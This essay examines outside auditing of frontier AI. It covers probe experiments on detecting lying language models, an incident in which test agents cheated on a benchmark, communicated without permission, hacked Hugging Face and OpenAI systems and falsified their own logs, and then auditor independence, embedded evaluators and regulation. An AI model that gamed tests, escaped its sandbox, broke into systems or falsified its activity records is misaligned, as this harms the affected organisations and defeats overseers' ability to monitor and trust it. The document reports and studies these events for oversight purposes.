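In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether deeper access helps auditors by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking people to find it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only send queries did not.

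The result supports Casper and colleagues, but a contest between a few teams can't establish how large the advantage is. The successful auditors had both the model's weights and its training data, and the other team had neither. If the training data revealed the objective, an auditor might have found it without the weights, and a developer worried about theft could safely offer much less than full white-box access. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would take an experiment that varies one resource at a time.

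### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal and colleagues ran similar experiments with different resources. They think the debate about access has neglected an auditor's need for data and computing power. If a company refuses to reveal a model's internals, an auditor might be able to make up for it by sending more queries or analysing the answers more thoroughly.

They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns to answer one audit question. The probe receives whatever the auditor may see of the model under audit. It learns from cases in which the researchers know the right answer, and they then score it on new cases. They varied three quantities:

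- Access, ℓ, starts with the model's output alone. The next step adds a raw score or the probabilities of the words, and further steps add the activations of the model's internal layers one at a time, working back from the output.
- Data, n, is the number of queries.
- Compute, p, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

For each combination, they recorded

P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score of any probe design they tried with those resources.

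They then drew lines joining the combinations that gave equal scores, like contour lines on a map. Suppose a probe that uses only outputs needs 1,000 queries to match the score that a probe with access to one internal layer reaches with 100. Access to that layer then saves 900 queries, and the auditor and the company can negotiate over whether to provide the access or the extra queries. If no number of queries brings the output-only probe up to the other probe's score, the auditor has to insist on access.

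| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
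| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one internal layer |

**Fairness.** Each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which indicated which of two groups the input belonged to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between the average predictions for the two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers to have a wide gap and others a narrow one, so that the probe's data would cover a range.

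More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. If an auditor compares the share of yes answers in two groups of equal size, and about half of all answers are yes, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1/√n, where n is the total number of queries. The standard error is therefore about 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100.

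**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different one. A lender under audit might do this by answering a question about a rejected applicant with the model's decision on a similar applicant it approved. The researchers chose the substitute query to be as close as possible to the original while producing the opposite prediction.

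Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had and however large it was, because a yes alone doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, so even full access to the layers left many manipulations undetected. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

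**Lies.** The third task used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had standing instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

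Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Making the probe 25 times as large raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21. Mistral was also the only model for which extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who chose the level of access by testing Gemma would have set it too low for Mistral.

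The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intention. With full access and the most data, AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, the probes did about as well as guessing for two of the models. More training data usually made the problem worse for probes with access to internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

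### What simulated audits leave open

The lie experiment includes a small version of the unknown-hazard problem, whereas in the other experiments the auditor knew exactly what to look for. The result suggests that access alone will not solve the problem, because a probe can have deep access to a model and still detect only the kind of deception it was trained on.

The simulated auditor could also learn from many cases with known answers, which real auditors rarely can. For the fairness task, the cases came from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers had measured. Nobody has a thousand versions of a leading chatbot, each labeled with its flaws. Goyal and colleagues say their procedure is for researchers in a controlled setting, who can use it to advise on how much access auditors should get.

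The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the contour plots use the best of 64 runs on the test data, while a real auditor gets one attempt and can't know whether it was a lucky one. But a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

Access in this study went no further than the activations. That isn't enough to calculate attacks, train the target model further, read documents or question staff, which are many of the things Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to do. The dishonest developer in the study replaced a whole answer but didn't try to forge activations to match a story. Goyal and colleagues think forging many layers of activations would be harder than changing one output, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

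Even so, the study gives a sensible starting point for deciding how much access to demand. If the audit concerns the average of a model's outputs, as with bias in hiring decisions, running many queries may be enough. If the developer or the model itself could have arranged the outputs to mislead, the auditor needs evidence beyond the outputs. The query-only team's failure in the auditing game fits this pattern.

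### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft of the model's weights, because a competitor or hostile government with a copy could use the model without paying for its training and without its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues point out that even queries carry some risk, because people have used them to work out features of a private model, extract its training data and train imitations. Training data and user conversations may also contain personal information that the company has no right to share, and export controls can restrict which foreign nationals may see technical details. Companies may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will pass ideas from one to another.

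The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a developer's own teams know their systems far better than outsiders do, and that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it. That is true, and the gap in knowledge is a reason to give outsiders documents and time with staff, since both help to close it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, because a developer who sees their test questions can train a model on them. Any arrangement therefore has to protect each side's confidential information from the other.

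Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. Technical safeguards let auditors run analyses remotely while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor might develop an analysis on a mock version of the model, then submit it to run on the real one. Physical safeguards have auditors work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards rely on confidentiality agreements and penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies constantly try to recruit them.

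Some of the technical safeguards are still immature. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how remote evaluators could go beyond black-box testing without endangering either side's data. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both parties' secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For now, bringing auditors on site seems more practical for sensitive work.

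The risk of theft justifies caution with the weights of a leading model. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of trials behind a published result, or to refuse an interview with the person who approved a release. Apollo Research argues that an outside reviewer can examine sensitive details of training and publish only the conclusion, which would let a company support its claims without revealing those details to competitors.

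### The Hugging Face incident

Deep access has limited use if it comes too late. Before a release, outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days, and they have often received only the final version of the model. An incident in July 2026 showed the weakness of this arrangement.

While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, the models broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to a research model that the company kept for internal use and was running with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Nearly all the others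 were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

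In training runs during May and June, agents had already communicated without permission and reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when a security problem arose on 5 July, the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the earlier behaviour was. They fixed the immediate problem, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

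Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper also argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, an arrangement it has begun to try at OpenAI.

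The argument is hard to dispute for the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. An auditor who waited for a final version would never have examined it. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol might have given a hint, since in UK AISI's simulations that model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 7% of runs, but they couldn't have shown what a different model was doing on OpenAI's servers in June.

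Earlier access would not have guaranteed a better outcome. Some of OpenAI's own staff, who had employee access, saw the behaviour in May, but the people who needed to know did not learn how important it was. An outside evaluator would have had to notice it among a vast number of training records, recognise what it meant, and tell someone with the power to stop the tests. We can't know whether outsiders looking specifically for agents escaping their restrictions would have done better.

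### What the outside investigators could examine

After the incident, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What instructions did they have?
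3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' activity before 26 June and after 13 July, although the agents later broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

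The visits show how much an investigation depends on time and data. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 records from a broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. They say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

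Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators can't rule out that the assistants lied. In at least 7% of the original records, an agent had also falsified parts of the log of its own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

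METR and Redwood could read the research model's written reasoning, which is more than most outside evaluators get, but they lacked even black-box access, meaning they could not send the model queries. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable security measure, but it meant that nobody could rerun the episode under altered conditions, the way UK AISI did when it investigated Claude Mythos 5.

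OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states at the beginning that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how little authority auditors have, while METR calls it an excellent precedent. Both descriptions seem fair. Three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted records of a serious failure within weeks of its discovery, but on terms that the company was free to refuse.

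It was also a factual investigation, not a full audit, because it had no pass-or-fail criteria for OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry, including into the causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published its own explanation of those causes, reporting that both complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. METR did not see that explanation before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

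## Whether auditors are independent and whether their findings are acted on

OpenAI invited the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, agreed on their questions with them, chose the first records they read, and could redact their report. This gave the company several chances to influence the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

An auditor is independent to the extent that the developer can't influence the audit's conclusion. Developers exert most of their influence through four decisions: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, and who may redact or publish the findings. The table shows who usually makes these decisions for three kinds of auditor.

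| Decision | Firm that a developer hires | Government institute | Researcher with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer | The government | The researcher |
| Payment | The developer | Taxpayers | A university, a grant or the researcher |
| Scope | The developer, alone or with the auditor | The institute, within the access developers agree to | The researcher, within what any customer can reach |
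| Publication | Often the developer | The institute or the government | The researcher, at some legal risk |

An auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another. For example, a tester paid by the developer may be free to publish everything, while an unpaid tester may have signed an agreement that lets the developer redact the report.

### Auditors that developers hire

Payment can affect an auditor even if the developer never asks for a favourable report. Suppose an auditor charges $400,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lightest kind of audit, and hopes to do five more for the same developer. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, the auditor can expect to lose

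0.3 × 5 × $400,000 = $600,000

in future fees, which is more than the fee for the audit itself.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment at some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than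 a judgment that an AI model isn't deceptive.

Anthropic has proposed a similar change for AI. According to The Decoder, it wants the law to require certain developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor. Since a fee is a financial tie, the rule would probably work best if a common fund paid the evaluators, as one did in Gujarat.

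The terms on which outside evaluators can publish their findings vary a good deal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, surveyed AI companies about their outside evaluators. The answers it offered ranged from letting evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model was released to having the company review the report and publish it itself.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Google DeepMind paid its outside testers for their time and let them choose their own methods. DeepMind's own experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. This leaves a lot to the company's judgment, because there is no common scale for severity and a rating can determine whether a problem delays a release.

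### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as UK AISI, so these institutes don't depend on fees from developers. UK AISI has published findings unfavorable to developers, including that all five models it tested for cheating had cheated. But its access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked one report could offer less access for the next.

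Governments also have interests of their own, so an institute can be entirely independent of developers and still publish very little. A government may want a domestic company to succeed, or may keep a finding secret because an enemy could use it. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) complains that almost nobody knows what is in the US government's framework for evaluating which leading models companies can release. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

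### Researchers with no agreement

Researchers who haven't signed an agreement with a developer can investigate any question and publish whatever they find. METR labels its evaluations by whether the developer took part. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as "Partnership" and a June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models as "No company involvement". Both Chinese developers let people download model weights, so METR didn't need their help.

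Most leading American models are closed, so a researcher without an agreement with the developer has to use them as a customer. Customers get only black-box access, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which red-teamers need to make. The developer can close their accounts, and in the United States they may also worry about lawsuits under computer-crime or copyright law. This can discourage research even if no developer ever sues, because a cautious university lawyer may stop the project.

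A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or punish researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules might forbid them to read other users' data or to publish a working attack before the developer has had time to respond. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommend that developers combine safe harbours with programmes for flaw disclosure, the organised reporting of faults by outsiders. They use "flaw" broadly, so it covers harmful behaviour that involves no break-in. In practice, flaw disclosure could work much as it does in computer security:

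1. The researcher writes a report in a standard format, giving the version of the model, the prompts, how to reproduce the fault and whom it might hurt.
2. The researcher sends the report privately to the developer, and a shared channel passes it to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.
3. The developer has a fixed period to investigate and make a repair.
4. The researcher publishes the finding, whether or not the developer has fixed it.

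The shared channel is useful because different companies' models often have the same weaknesses, so attacks developed on a downloadable model can succeed against private ones.

A safe harbour protects researchers only from legal action by the company that offers it, not from prosecutors, and people may disagree about what counts as good faith. A criminal could also pretend to be a researcher, although the rules wouldn't protect anyone who used or sold an attack. Above all, a safe harbour doesn't give researchers extra access, so it wouldn't help them study a model that a company keeps for internal use.

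### The proposal to embed evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its own risk staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to admit a team of such evaluators. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and thinks embedded evaluators are the main way to verify that they do. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

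Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. According to Krywko's summary of the terms, evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Amodei also gave a reason for letting outsiders in, which Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He admitted that although Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Readers can check the reasoning in those reports but can't check what the company left out.

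Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control.
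2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
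4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should get the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff candidly and one to one. The company may make exceptions to protect the data of customers and other third parties.

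These conditions are stricter than Amodei's terms on redaction because the letter sets a time limit. The fourth condition also covers the risk that an evaluator who has the right to publish will hold back for fear of a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. A list of who selects, pays and publishes can miss that risk.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement in detail, so readers can compare them with the letter's conditions.

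| Condition in the letter | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Different viewpoints | OpenAI has agreements with four organisations |
| Transparency | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
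| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Access | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected the conclusions, which should let readers judge how much the limits mattered.

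The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to such a model. If evaluators found similar behaviour under Transluce's terms, the board's safety committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

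Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the employee said. This rule keeps gossip about OpenAI from being published, but it also lets the company block some of the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

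Employees may not be able to speak freely with assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

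The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but people outside the company shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

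Mowshowitz concludes that people should welcome the pilots, because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but recognise that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

### The risk of capture

Giving auditors generous access can weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks start to belong to the company, which makes the company harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

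The banking precedent supports both their worry and Amodei's proposal. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors had legal powers and public salaries, which the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

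AI auditing is a small field, and some auditors have personal or professional ties to AI developers. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had just left for METR. METR says that it takes no funding from leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Such ties don't show that anyone biased a finding, but readers need to know about them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

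Keeping auditors outside the building would reduce this risk, but they would then miss the dangers that arise, according to Apollo Research, during training and internal use. Chiodo also insists that auditors need "access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. His two demands are hard to meet together, since it is difficult to question a company's staff for months without getting to know them.

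To ease the conflict, embedded evaluators could gather the evidence and a second group that never works at the company could interpret it. Companies could also limit how long each evaluator stays, although a newcomer needs time to learn how the company works. Both measures require more skilled people, and Chiodo already thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

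### Whether there is anything to verify

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is enough to audit. Companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it reported, but this is of little use if nobody knows whether those tests detect the danger. Cotra sees a role for outside evaluators but would also like more people to have access to the evidence itself.

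Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* distinguishes access from evidence. An evaluator may spend months inside a company and leave with only an impression that the staff are careful. To turn access into evidence, the evaluator has to record which claim each document or experiment bears on, how much of the material it covers, and what result would have counted against the company.

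Apollo's pilot at OpenAI goes some way towards this, because it has four definite claims to assess. One is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute that claim, but finding none would support it only as far as Apollo's methods can detect an attempt. Another of the four claims is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that is false, the first claim is much harder to establish.

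The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, is more concerned about which harms assessors choose to look for. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The same concern applies to OpenAI's pilots, which concentrate on models that might act against their developers. Even perfect reports from these pilots would reveal little about whether models flatter users or make unfair hiring decisions.

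In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the legal scholar Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends partly on what happens after evaluators report a problem. An embedded team cannot stop a release, and a company that ignores its advice risks only embarrassment, and then only if the public finds out.

### How often companies respond

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure what companies do with outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

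Most of these findings didn't call for a repair. Using the developers' published safety frameworks as the standard, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

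It doesn't follow that companies ignored the other 154. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. It may also retrain the whole model and never list which faults this removed. All of these would count as no response. If u is the share of the 154 findings that companies dealt with in such ways, the true response rate is

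(25 + 154u) / 179.

| Share of the 154 with an unpublished or unattributed fix | True response rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 78% |

Nobody outside the companies knows u. OpenAI says that outside assessments have helped shape its release decisions, which is some reason to think u is above zero. The sample may also make companies look less responsive than they are, because some evaluators report privately before a release, and a problem that the company fixes at once may never appear in a public report. Companies also had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

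However, a company can publish a repair that doesn't work, or that stops only the exact prompt in the report. FAR.AI also found that an old published jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which shows that at least some developers leave known faults unfixed. The 86% is best understood as the share of serious findings for which the public can't tell whether the company took suitable action. This uncertainty is itself a problem, because a hospital that has built a product on the model needs to know whether a fault is still there.

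The researchers also documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, but only one case involved binding action. A jailbreak in one model needs a repair rather than a new law, so these low numbers are less damning than they look. An evaluation can also influence policy without leading to any repair. NPR reports that a recent outside assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

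The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would give a developer 60 days to state publicly, with reasons, whether it has fixed the problem, disputes the finding or accepts the risk for each serious finding. It could keep the technical details private. Researchers repeating the study would then not have to guess u.

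Such a procedure can reasonably include time for repairs before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI includes time for repairs among the seven principles it wants assessors to follow. The case for delay is strong when a report contains a working attack, but much weaker when the finding is that managers skipped a review, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker.

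### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. They also offer a limited safe harbour by promising not to retaliate against outside evaluators to whom they give access after release, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. Developers still choose their evaluators, so the code doesn't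 remove the evaluators' incentive to please them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require them to use any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under SB 53 and also covers its commitments under the EU code.

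No US federal law requires an outside audit of a leading model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits.

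The industry may also set up its own body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. A shared body could stop a developer from seeking out a lenient auditor, but its members would all have an interest in tests that their models can pass.

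Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

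The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest towards embedding, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies would neither choose nor pay the evaluators, but the evaluators could still grow too close to company staff. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028.
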